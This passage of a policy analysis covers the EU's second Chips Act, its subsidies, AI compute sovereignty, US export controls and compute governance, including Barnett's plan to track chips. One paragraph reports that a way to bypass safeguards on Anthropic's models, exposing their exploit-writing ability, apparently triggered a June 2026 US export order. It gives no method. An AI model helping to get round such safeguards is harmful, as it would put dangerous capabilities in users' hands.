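The Commission proposed a replacement on 3 June 2026. It keeps the three pillars but puts more weight on demand, because the Commission's evaluation had found that new European plants might struggle to find buyers. The evaluators knew little about those buyers. Lotito notes that only seven companies answered their survey of industrial chip users.

One new tool is innovation procurement, in which public bodies agree to buy a product that companies have not yet developed. A start-up with such a contract can show investors that it has a customer. The European Commission wants €5 billion of these purchases by 2035, in fields including cars, energy, health and AI. It also plans "grand challenges", such as designing a European accelerator for data centres.

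Public buyers could also weigh security of supply alongside price when they order equipment for critical infrastructure such as energy, water and telecoms. Bidders would declare where their chips come from. Chips for these services cost about €25.6 billion in 2025, and the Commission estimates that public bodies buy 15 to 30 per cent of the equipment. The rule would therefore affect chips worth €3.8 billion to €7.7 billion, which supports Bruegel's doubt that procurement can do much for this industry.

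The rule would have almost no effect on AI hardware. It favours chips from "domestic or equivalent" suppliers, and the Commission treats the data-centre segment as already supplied almost entirely by such companies. This is because American firms design the accelerators and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. The rule would mainly discourage the use of cheap Chinese chips in industrial equipment. The EU would get a more secure supply of mature-node chips, but no new demand for European accelerators.

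The proposal also widens the definition of "first of a kind". Design, materials, equipment, circuit boards and packaging would clearly qualify, and resilience would count alongside novelty, even at mature nodes. The impact assessment gives Nexperia as the example. Under this reading, a government could subsidise a European plant that packages ordinary diodes, provided the plant did not duplicate capacity that private companies already planned.

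Permits should come faster too. The European Commission finds that the design and permit stage takes 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing regions. It assumes that a year of delay adds 5 per cent to a project's cost, so the extra months add about 3.1 per cent, or €625 million on a €20 billion factory.

#### A leading-edge plant

The most expensive idea is a plant that combines leading-edge manufacturing with chiplets and 3D packaging, which stacks dies. The Commission gives it the highest priority among its planned "strategic projects" and expects pilot production between 2030 and 2033. The proposal's explanatory memorandum does not name a company to run it. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips of this kind in volume outside China. Japan, in a similar position, founded a new company, Rapidus, which licenses its process from IBM.

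The impact assessment gives no separate cost for the plant, but one can be calculated from its two scenarios. Both assume €40 billion of investment, €15 billion of it public.

| | Mature and specialised plants only | With one leading-edge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wafers a month | 222,000 | 108,000 |
| Extra revenue a year | €6.6 billion | €11.5 billion |

The leading-edge plant in the second scenario makes 25,000 wafers a month, so the other plants make 83,000. At the first scenario's cost per wafer, they would cost about €15 billion, which leaves €25 billion for the leading-edge plant. That is within the Commission's general cost range for such a factory.

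By the same method, the mature plants would earn about €2.5 billion of the €11.5 billion, and the leading-edge plant the other €9 billion. The leading-edge plant would process 300,000 wafers a year, so each would have to sell for about €30,000, roughly what TSMC reportedly charges for its newest process. The scenario therefore assumes that a new European plant would be full and could charge the market leader's prices. Intel, which had far more experience, could not find enough customers for its planned plant in Magdeburg.

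The Commission expects the whole €40 billion package to bring in €380 million to €662 million a year in extra taxes. At that rate, public budgets would take between 23 and 39 years to recover the €15 billion, before counting interest. To justify the spending, governments would also need to value the security the chips provide.

The funding is not yet secured. The Commission hopes that most of the EU's part will come from a proposed European Competitiveness Fund in the 2028 to 2034 budget, which governments and Parliament are still negotiating. It calls its figures illustrative. In November 2026 the European Semiconductor Industry Association asked for money in that budget reserved for semiconductor projects (ESIA, *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034*, 2026). Without it, chip plants would compete with other industrial projects for the same fund.

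The EU is putting a smaller sum, €525 million, into chip design start-ups, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026). The Commission estimates that developing an advanced chip on a 2 nm process can cost up to $1 billion. At that cost, the whole programme would pay for little more than half of one, but it could support many simpler designs or the early stages of a few ambitious ones.

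#### Progress by December 2026

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the first draft of the proposal's impact assessment a negative opinion in January 2026. The board, which checks the quality of such assessments, asked among other things how much sovereignty the EU wanted for each type of chip. It accepted a revised version in March, with reservations, and still thought the analysis of how money might be wasted was too thin.

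On 20 November the proposal was still with Parliament's committee on industry, research and energy, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), which criticises the impact assessment for setting no operational objectives. The Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local politicians, had tentatively scheduled its opinion for 2 and 3 December, according to EPP-CoR's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). Parliament and the Council each have to settle a position before they can negotiate a final text, so the law is unlikely to pass before 2027. The 2023 act applies until then.

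### Self-sufficiency or indispensability

The argument over money reflects a disagreement about what it should buy. Some want Europe to make more of the chips it uses, including AI chips, while others want it to hold steps in the supply chain that foreign companies need and keep importing the rest.

The Commission's leading-edge plant belongs to the first approach, even though the Commission says it wants an open economy. Bruegel reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wants both AI and mature chips to be designed and made in Europe. France, Poland, Austria and Lithuania have suggested that European plants could soon meet at least part of the demand for advanced chips. In January 2026, Parliament asked for the new act to put AI chips first.

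The case for making chips in Europe is strongest if Taiwan's factories stop working. After a blockade or an earthquake there, Europe would have nobody to bargain with, even if it owned every important machine and material in the industry. A plant on its own territory would keep producing, and it wouldn't have to be enormous. A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 dies of the size Nvidia uses in Blackwell. If two-thirds of them worked, the Commission's hypothetical plant could make 12 million working dies a year, enough for 6 million two-die accelerators.

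To make that many accelerators, however, the plant would need much that Europe lacks. Nvidia or another designer would have to adapt a chip to the plant's process. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron would have to supply tens of millions of memory stacks, and the plant's 3D packaging would have to work at a scale that only TSMC has reached. Some of the machines would be American, so the US government could require licences for the output. A war over Taiwan would probably disrupt Korean memory supplies as well. The plant would make Europe less dependent on Taiwan, but Europe would still need the United States and South Korea.

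Orgalim, the association of Europe's technology industries, complains in *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision* that policy has concentrated too much on chips below 5 nm, which make up only a fraction of European demand. Carmakers and machine builders, who buy most of Europe's chips, mainly need older ones. New European data centres will change this mix, but their owners mostly buy finished accelerators from Nvidia and have little say in where those are made.

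Bruegel argues that Europe should aim to be indispensable instead. It considers leading-edge production in the EU unrealistic in the near future, because Asia's advantage lies in dense supplier networks and engineers' unwritten know-how. It wants governments to map the supply chain in detail and then decide which European strengths to defend or build up and which foreign dependencies to reduce. The Centre for Future Generations has named photonics and advanced packaging tools as candidates.

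There is a good financial case for supporting Europe's toolmakers. In a narrow market, small amounts of public money can matter a lot. The €15 billion the Commission has in mind for factories is about 25 times the 2024 revenue of Besi, the Dutch maker of bonding machines, and a small part of it might be enough to keep European toolmakers ahead. Europe already sells over a quarter of the world's chipmaking equipment and is gaining share, whereas its share of chip sales is falling. Companies such as ASML and Besi also sell worldwide, so they do not depend on European buyers agreeing to pay more.

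Governments struggle to turn a strong company into political influence. ASML holds the firmest position of any European firm, yet Washington has pressed the Netherlands into one export restriction after another. Subsidising a weaker chokepoint will not help if governments are unwilling to use it. Governments may also pay companies for research they would have done anyway, or see the resulting factories built in Malaysia, where both Besi and Infineon have expanded. Indispensability can deter another government from causing an emergency, but it does not supply chips during one.

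Bruegel also reports that even countries with large chip industries have few officials who work only on semiconductors, and that the European Semiconductor Board has no mandate to coordinate industrial policy. Choosing the right bottleneck ten years ahead would be hard even for experts with good data. Governments may keep choosing factories partly because they are easier to choose and ministers can be seen opening them.

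Officially, every member state supports indispensability. In September 2025, all 27 signed the declaration of the Semicon Coalition, which the Dutch government had started. According to Lotito, the declaration calls the 20 per cent target "unrealistic and too broad" and proposes prosperity, indispensability and resilience as goals instead. The Commission has adopted all three as tests for its strategic projects. A photonics programme and a leading-edge factory could both pass them, so governments will choose between the two only when they divide up the budget after 2027, and one leading-edge plant could absorb most of it.

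### What the subsidies do for security of supply

The existing subsidies make sense mainly as insurance for European industry. ESMC fills a gap, since most of the EU's installed capacity is at 40 nm and above, while newer cars increasingly need denser chips. Infineon's and STMicroelectronics' plants strengthen the supply of power chips. The shortage of 2021 and 2022 cost European carmakers an estimated €100 billion. If the new plants prevented about a seventh of that loss in one comparable crisis, the €13.75 billion of aid would pay for itself.

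It is uncertain whether the subsidized plants would protect European carmakers from a shortage. Outside a declared crisis, the plants sell to whoever pays. ESMC's wafers will also need packaging, which its subsidy does not cover. If the packaging is done in Asia, European carmakers could be as exposed to disruption there as they were at the plant in Dongguan.

The large first-of-a-kind awards also left out the cheap diodes and small transistors that Nexperia sells, which caused trouble in 2025. The second act would let governments support plants that make these parts, and that may be its most useful change for security of supply. Such support would cost far less than a leading-edge factory but would be harder to sustain, because Chinese companies keep lowering prices and a subsidised European plant might need help for as long as they do.

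### What the subsidies do for leverage over AI

These subsidies have bought Europe very little leverage over frontier AI. If Germany withheld every chip that ESMC makes, American AI companies would barely be affected, but Bosch, Infineon, NXP and their customers would be hurt immediately. The plants at Crolles, Erfurt and Graz would be no more useful for making such a threat.

Infineon's new plant is a partial exception because AI data centres need its output. It puts more of the world's power chip capacity on German territory, where an export ban would apply directly. But a new factory mainly makes chips less scarce, which weakens any threat that the 2026 shortage made possible. Leaving the shortage alone would have given a government more leverage over AI companies, but it would not have been sensible industrial policy.

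A leading-edge plant would change this less than one might expect from its price. If it supplied 5 per cent of the world's leading-edge foundry capacity in the 2030s and Europe withheld all of it from American customers, they would pay between 1 and 11 per cent more for leading-edge manufacturing, by the substitution formula. Few American designers would have moved their chips to the European plant, and those that had would be the customers it most needed to keep.

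Governments gain some influence over the companies they subsidise. They can ask for priority supply in a crisis, a share of profits or production capacity for European chip designers. The US government went further when it took a stake in Intel. European governments could write similar terms into the contract for a leading-edge plant, for example by reserving part of its capacity for accelerators ordered by European data centres. They would have to agree these terms before paying, because once the plant is built, its owner knows that they cannot easily let it fail.

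## Chip sovereignty and control over AI compute

Chip factories and AI data centres bring different benefits, and neither gives a government much say over the AI models that run on the chips, although European politicians defend both as steps towards sovereignty. In June 2026 Europeans lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models because of a letter from the US Commerce Department, and they would have lost it even if a factory in Dresden had made every chip that Anthropic used.

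### Four meanings of sovereignty

A government that wants sovereignty over AI may be after any of four abilities:

- making the chips on its own territory;
- hosting the data centres that train and run the models;
- owning those data centres, and the accelerators in them, through domestic companies or the state;
- having legal power over the companies behind the models and cloud services, so that its officials can order them to serve a customer or to stop.

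Taiwan makes most of the world's accelerators but has little of the world's AI compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Taiwan and all other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. Foreign companies own most of the accelerators that leave TSMC's packaging lines, and the Commerce Department's letter applied equally to users in Taipei and Paris.

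*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds a similar gap between companies and territory. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine of the supply-chain positions it tracks, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. In Vietnam the pattern is reversed, as domestic firms hold one position and the territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. The report notes that neither a company's headquarters nor its local activity is enough to give a government control.

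| Place | Makes AI accelerators | Hosts large AI data centres | Local owners | Legal power over leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Some | Most of the world's | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's | Few | Few | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Building a very large campus | Shared with US companies | No |
| European Union | No | Some | Few | Only over their sale in the EU |

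*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies an older idea from political science, interdependence sovereignty, a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders. The EU is strongest here. The paper mainly applies the idea to the control of data flows, but the AI Act works similarly, since it can keep a model out of the European market. However, the EU cannot make a foreign company deliver a model that the company's own government has told it to withhold.

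### Where the compute is and who owns it

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break control over compute into three questions: how much of it lies on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies sell the accelerators. They answer these for nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the providers run 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centres, and 132 of them have AI accelerators. Those 132 are in 33 countries, 24 of which have the equipment to train models. European providers such as OVHcloud matter in their own region but hold little of the world market.

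Counting cloud regions gives a small site the same weight as a huge one, and counting only public clouds leaves out the private clusters that some AI developers build for themselves. Europe looks weaker when compute is measured by performance. *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* (Dubach, 2026), a commentary on European dependence, gives the EU 4.8 per cent of the world's measured GPU cluster performance, against 74.5 per cent for the United States and 14.1 per cent for China. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a Federal Reserve note, had reported the same EU share from Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters up to July 2025.

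That database covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Epoch AI believed the sample was broadly representative but has since retired the database. The 4.8 per cent is therefore a rough estimate for mid-2025, but it is probably good enough to show that Europe had about a twentieth of the total rather than a fifth.

Haag describes the shares as compute that countries control, but the database sorts clusters by physical location. Nebius, a cloud company headquartered in Amsterdam, planned a 300-megawatt data centre in New Jersey, which Epoch AI lists as American. A Microsoft cluster in Sweden would count as European. The figure measures where compute is hosted, so Europe's share by ownership could be higher or lower.

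Europe is shorter of AI hardware than of data centres in general. By Haag's figures, the EU had about 2,250 data centres in 2024, more than half the United States' 4,049. American GPU cluster performance, however, was fifteen times the EU's. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that Europe still lagged behind the United States and China in both construction and planned investment in February 2026.

Newer data show the American share growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures, puts the American share of new AI compute at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, leaving 22 per cent for all other countries, including China. Epoch AI can work this out from customs records because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so exports from there cover most of the world's supply.

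Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs, so a government that wanted to influence them through hardware would have to go through the companies that rent it to them.

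### What the EU plans to build

The EU's main answer is the AI gigafactory, a publicly supported data centre for training and running large models. Despite its name, a gigafactory makes no chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the original plan as four or five sites of about 100,000 processors each, run by European-led consortia under InvestAI, a programme that aims to raise €200 billion. By November 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was speaking of seven sites for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*.

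That works out at €4.3 billion a site, or a little under $5 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster at three to five billion dollars, so the budget would roughly buy seven sites of the original size, with about 700,000 accelerators in total. Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI data centre in Tennessee, has about 550,000, and SpaceX plans to reach a million.

European industrial electricity costs about twice as much as American, but the difference is small compared with the cost of AI hardware. A 100,000-GPU cluster draws roughly 155 megawatts, or 1.4 million megawatt-hours a year. If American power costs $80 a megawatt-hour, paying double adds about $110 million a year. The hardware costs $4 billion, or $800 million a year over five years, so the more expensive power adds about 14 per cent to the annual hardware cost.

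The EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). Suppose Europe starts from 4.8 per cent and the world's capacity grows tenfold. Europe's share of the new capacity would then have to be

(0.15 × 10 − 0.048) / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.16.

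If the United States kept its early 2026 share, Europe would need nearly three-quarters of all the compute added elsewhere to reach 15 per cent of the world total. Faster world growth would barely change this, because reaching 15 per cent of the total always requires at least 15 per cent of the additions.

In one scenario in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an ambitious European strategy takes about 9 percentage points from the American share and 1.5 from the Chinese share. The forecast assumes that Europe makes itself more attractive to American AI companies and uses its position in the supply chain to obtain more US-made chips. The second assumption presupposes the leverage in dispute, so the scenario cannot be evidence for it.

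Building data centres also does little to produce European models. Only one of the 64 top large language models is European, according to the Straits Times column *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), which is sceptical of a proposal to spend about €800 billion over three years on a European frontier model. The seven gigafactories would cost less than 4% of that.

#### The Cloud and AI Development Act

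The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, in the same package as the second Chips Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes the act's aims as relieving the EU's lack of computing capacity and reducing its dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. Dubach estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 70 per cent of the EU cloud market. American law can require such companies to hand over data they hold, even when the data is stored in the EU.

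The proposal uses public purchasing to address this. It sorts cloud services into four assurance levels, whose standards for European ownership and location depend on how sensitive the work is, as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains. For sensitive workloads, it would in effect shut out non-EU providers. Few other European measures treat hosting, ownership and legal power as separate problems.

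Critics disagree about whether the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would change too much or too little. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents the objections of the CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, which says the act is discriminatory and risks severely fragmenting the market. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think the act is more likely to preserve the status quo. They object that it uses information-security tools to address dependence, and that its legal test, a contribution to preserving public order, would leave some public-sector work outside the strict rules. Both criticisms can be right, since the act could exclude American firms from a few sensitive contracts and leave most of the market unchanged.

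American companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell AI sovereignty products, which give customers more control over computing infrastructure, data and the local use of models. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reviews these products and finds that they often change how customers depend on foreign providers without ending that dependence. A ministry might gain control of its data, for example, and still rely on an American company for the software that runs the service.

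The act is some way from becoming law. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were working on it in November.

### Could a European chip asset have changed the June order?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company which of its exports need a licence, so that officials need not write a general rule. The letter named Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied even to foreigners working legally in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the likely trigger was a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Dubach notes that Anthropic disputed this and called the flaw in the safeguards narrow.

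Anthropic then switched off both models worldwide. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners and the company's foreign employees from the restrictions on the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Legal commentators called the order the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered chips or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Foreign use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export.

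The location of the servers made no difference. Businesses that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. A European gigafactory that rented its machines to Anthropic would also have stopped serving these models.

European governments did hold chip assets that American companies need. The difficulty is how long each takes to hurt.

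| European asset | What governments could withhold | When AI companies would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon and STMicroelectronics | Power chips for new racks | When buyers' stocks ran out |
| Intel's plant at Leixlip | Host processors for new servers | Over some months |
| ASML's new EUV machines | Extra capacity at chip factories | Months after the first missed delivery |
| ASML's engineers and spare parts | Upkeep of existing EUV machines | Within weeks or months |
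| The EU's planned leading-edge plant | Nothing before the 2030s | Not applicable |

The order kept the widely used model from foreigners for 19 days. Even if the Dutch government had withdrawn ASML's engineers on the first day, the effect would probably have been small by the end, and none of these measures would have affected accelerators already running in data centres. The American officials were also acting on a security concern about the models themselves, which a chip shortage would not resolve. If anything moved them towards a quick solution, it was more likely the American customers who had lost the same models than anything involving ASML.

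Chip assets might work better as a deterrent, before any order is issued. Dubach argues that an American cutoff could provoke a Dutch response that blocks leading-edge chipmaking, including in American factories, and that this possibility makes a cutoff less likely but no less harmful. ASML's monopoly was well known in June, yet the Commerce Department issued its order without an exception for allies. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because the order applied to all foreigners and officials in Washington may not have had Europe in mind. A long ban directed only at the EU would be a better test, and the threat from ASML would matter more in that case.

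In *ASML's warning for Europe*, Blackman reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, doubts Europe can steer events by directing where chips go. Fouquet argues that no region controls enough of the AI supply chain to do so, since memory, packaging and cloud services all lie elsewhere. He was criticising the crisis powers in the second Chips Act, and he has an interest in keeping ministers from interfering with ASML's orders. But his point fits the June case, in which European officials could have ordered chips to be supplied without getting any closer to gaining access to the model.

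To withstand such an order, a government needs a model it can run itself. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend "inference sovereignty", meaning domestic infrastructure that runs openly published or licensed models for government and critical services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The accelerators would be American, but a machine that a ministry already owns keeps running until it breaks or becomes too outdated, whereas officials can end access to an online service overnight.

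Open models are a good substitute for closed ones, but they have gaps in the areas where June's order mattered most. Epoch AI estimated in June that the best open models trailed the closed ones by about four months, according to Dubach. The Chinese company Moonshot then released an open model, Kimi K3. British and American government testers tried it on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, and it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models did so about 20 times. Defenders who rely on open models would therefore be weakest in the skill that had alarmed the Commerce Department. The US government has also considered restricting Chinese open models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights.

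### Controlling chips in other countries' data centres

In November 2026 the United States extended its control over AI chips in a way that doesn't depend on where the chips are hosted or who owns them. Chinese AI developers had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November requires an American licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

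Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents much of it to a developer in Beijing. The United States can claim control over this compute only because it runs on Nvidia chips. It can enforce that claim because the owner will want Nvidia's next generation of chips, along with spare parts and software updates, and could lose them by disobeying.

The rule may slow a developer of leading models, the hardest of the aims a government might pursue with compute. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate under such pressure, and the rule is only weeks old.

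Enforcement will be uneven because officials have to find out who is really renting a cluster, and customers can hide their identity, as Huawei did when it used a front company to order from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the compute China had.

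Europe is also exposed to US export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put ten EU countries in a top tier that could import chips without licences and the other seventeen in a second tier with caps. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. If it had stayed, an AI gigafactory's access to accelerators could have depended on which EU country it was in.

In principle the EU could write its own version of the American rule. Every leading accelerator comes from a factory that uses ASML's machines, so a European law could require a European licence for such chips wherever they go. Adopting and enforcing that law would be harder than drafting it. The Dutch government has called extraterritorial controls unacceptable between partners and would have to drop that objection. The EU would also need a way to punish companies that ignored the rule, and the only one available is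 to cut off ASML's customers, above all TSMC. Washington can punish a single data centre operator by refusing it chips, whereas the EU would have to threaten the manufacturer that supplies everyone.

### Why compute is easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is unusually governable. Compute is detectable because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, excludable because an owner or a government can physically keep chips from someone, and quantifiable because officials can count chips and work out their capabilities. The supply chain is also concentrated, so officials have few companies to watch.

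Data, algorithms and trained models have these properties only weakly. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A 100,000-GPU cluster, by contrast, needs 130 to 180 megawatts, which its owner would have trouble hiding from the local grid operator.

Quantifying compute takes only a short calculation. The total used in a training run is

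C = N × f × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, f is the operations each can perform per second, u is the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and t is the time in seconds. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it reaches 40 per cent of that, 100,000 of them pass the threshold in 29 days and 10,000 in about 290 days. A thousand would need nearly eight years. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can therefore say what it could not have trained.

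Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases a plan for restraining AI on this arithmetic. Governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective. The plan focuses on training because a model that takes tens of thousands of GPUs to train may need only a handful to run.

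Better algorithms make counting chips less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a month-long training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years. At the fast end, it would need fewer than 2,000 after one year. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting smaller clusters, so counting chips can give them time, though how much is very uncertain.

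### Should chip production stay concentrated?

Barnett calls the current concentration of the chip industry "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". Inspectors who watched the few factories and suppliers would know of almost every new accelerator. Finding chips after they are sold is much harder, as the estimates of smuggling into China show. Barnett therefore wants governments to limit the spread of chipmaking equipment, or at least to send it only to countries likely to accept inspection later.

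This is hard to reconcile with subsidies for new leading-edge factories, such as the one in the EU's second Chips Act. By the earlier estimate, the plant in the Commission's scenario could make the processors for about six million accelerators a year, enough for sixty clusters of 100,000 accelerators each, so inspectors could not ignore it. If Japan, India and others build such plants too, each country adds a site to inspect and a government with its own reasons to refuse inspection.

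Chip sovereignty conflicts less with tracking AI compute in Europe than it first appears. The EU would probably accept inspection, which meets Barnett's minimum condition. Its plant would also buy EUV machines from ASML and depend on memory from the same three companies as everyone else, so inspectors could check its output against those suppliers' records. A second maker of EUV machines, or a fourth large maker of high-bandwidth memory outside any agreement, would weaken tracking more than another factory in Germany would. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests how much memory matters. It expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory.

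Gigafactories fit Barnett's argument even better. Barnett worries about chips scattered among many small buyers and would have those buyers rent computing power from a few large data centres. Seven gigafactories, all large, publicly funded and at known addresses, would be among the easiest sites in the world to inspect.

The more serious objection is that most governments would have to leave the decisions to others. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Barnett's plan would start with an agreement between these two countries, each bringing along its allies, and it counts a wider spread of AI development as one of the obstacles. Other governments already have reason for doubt, since American officials issued the June order without published criteria and let Nvidia sell its H20 to China for a share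 of the proceeds.

Concentration also restrains some countries more than others. Tracking every chip can prevent a dangerous training run in a small state, but most of the chips are in the United States, and no other government can switch them off. If an American administration decided to race ahead, the other members of an agreement could do little except restrict the parts of the supply chain outside the United States, chiefly ASML's machines, Taiwan's factories and South Korea's memory. Someone who wants AI development to slow could therefore value European and Asian chokepoints as a check on Washington. But they would have reason to use them sparingly, because each threat gives American companies a reason to build replacements, which would make the industry less concentrated.

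Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that states outside the two leading powers take a middle course by pooling a deliberately small amount of compute, enough to keep essential services running if a foreign supplier withdrew. It argues that without this fallback, others can disregard those states' rules when it matters most. Pooled compute would make a refusal less damaging to these states, but it would not force an American or Chinese developer to change anything.

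European governments buy accelerators and would gain from having more suppliers, but they also host ASML and benefit from its position as the only supplier of EUV lithography machines. A tracking agreement would need ASML's records of where its machines are and the cooperation of Dutch officials, so the Netherlands could ask for a vote on how the signatories set and change the training threshold. Most countries host no such company and would need another way to get a vote.
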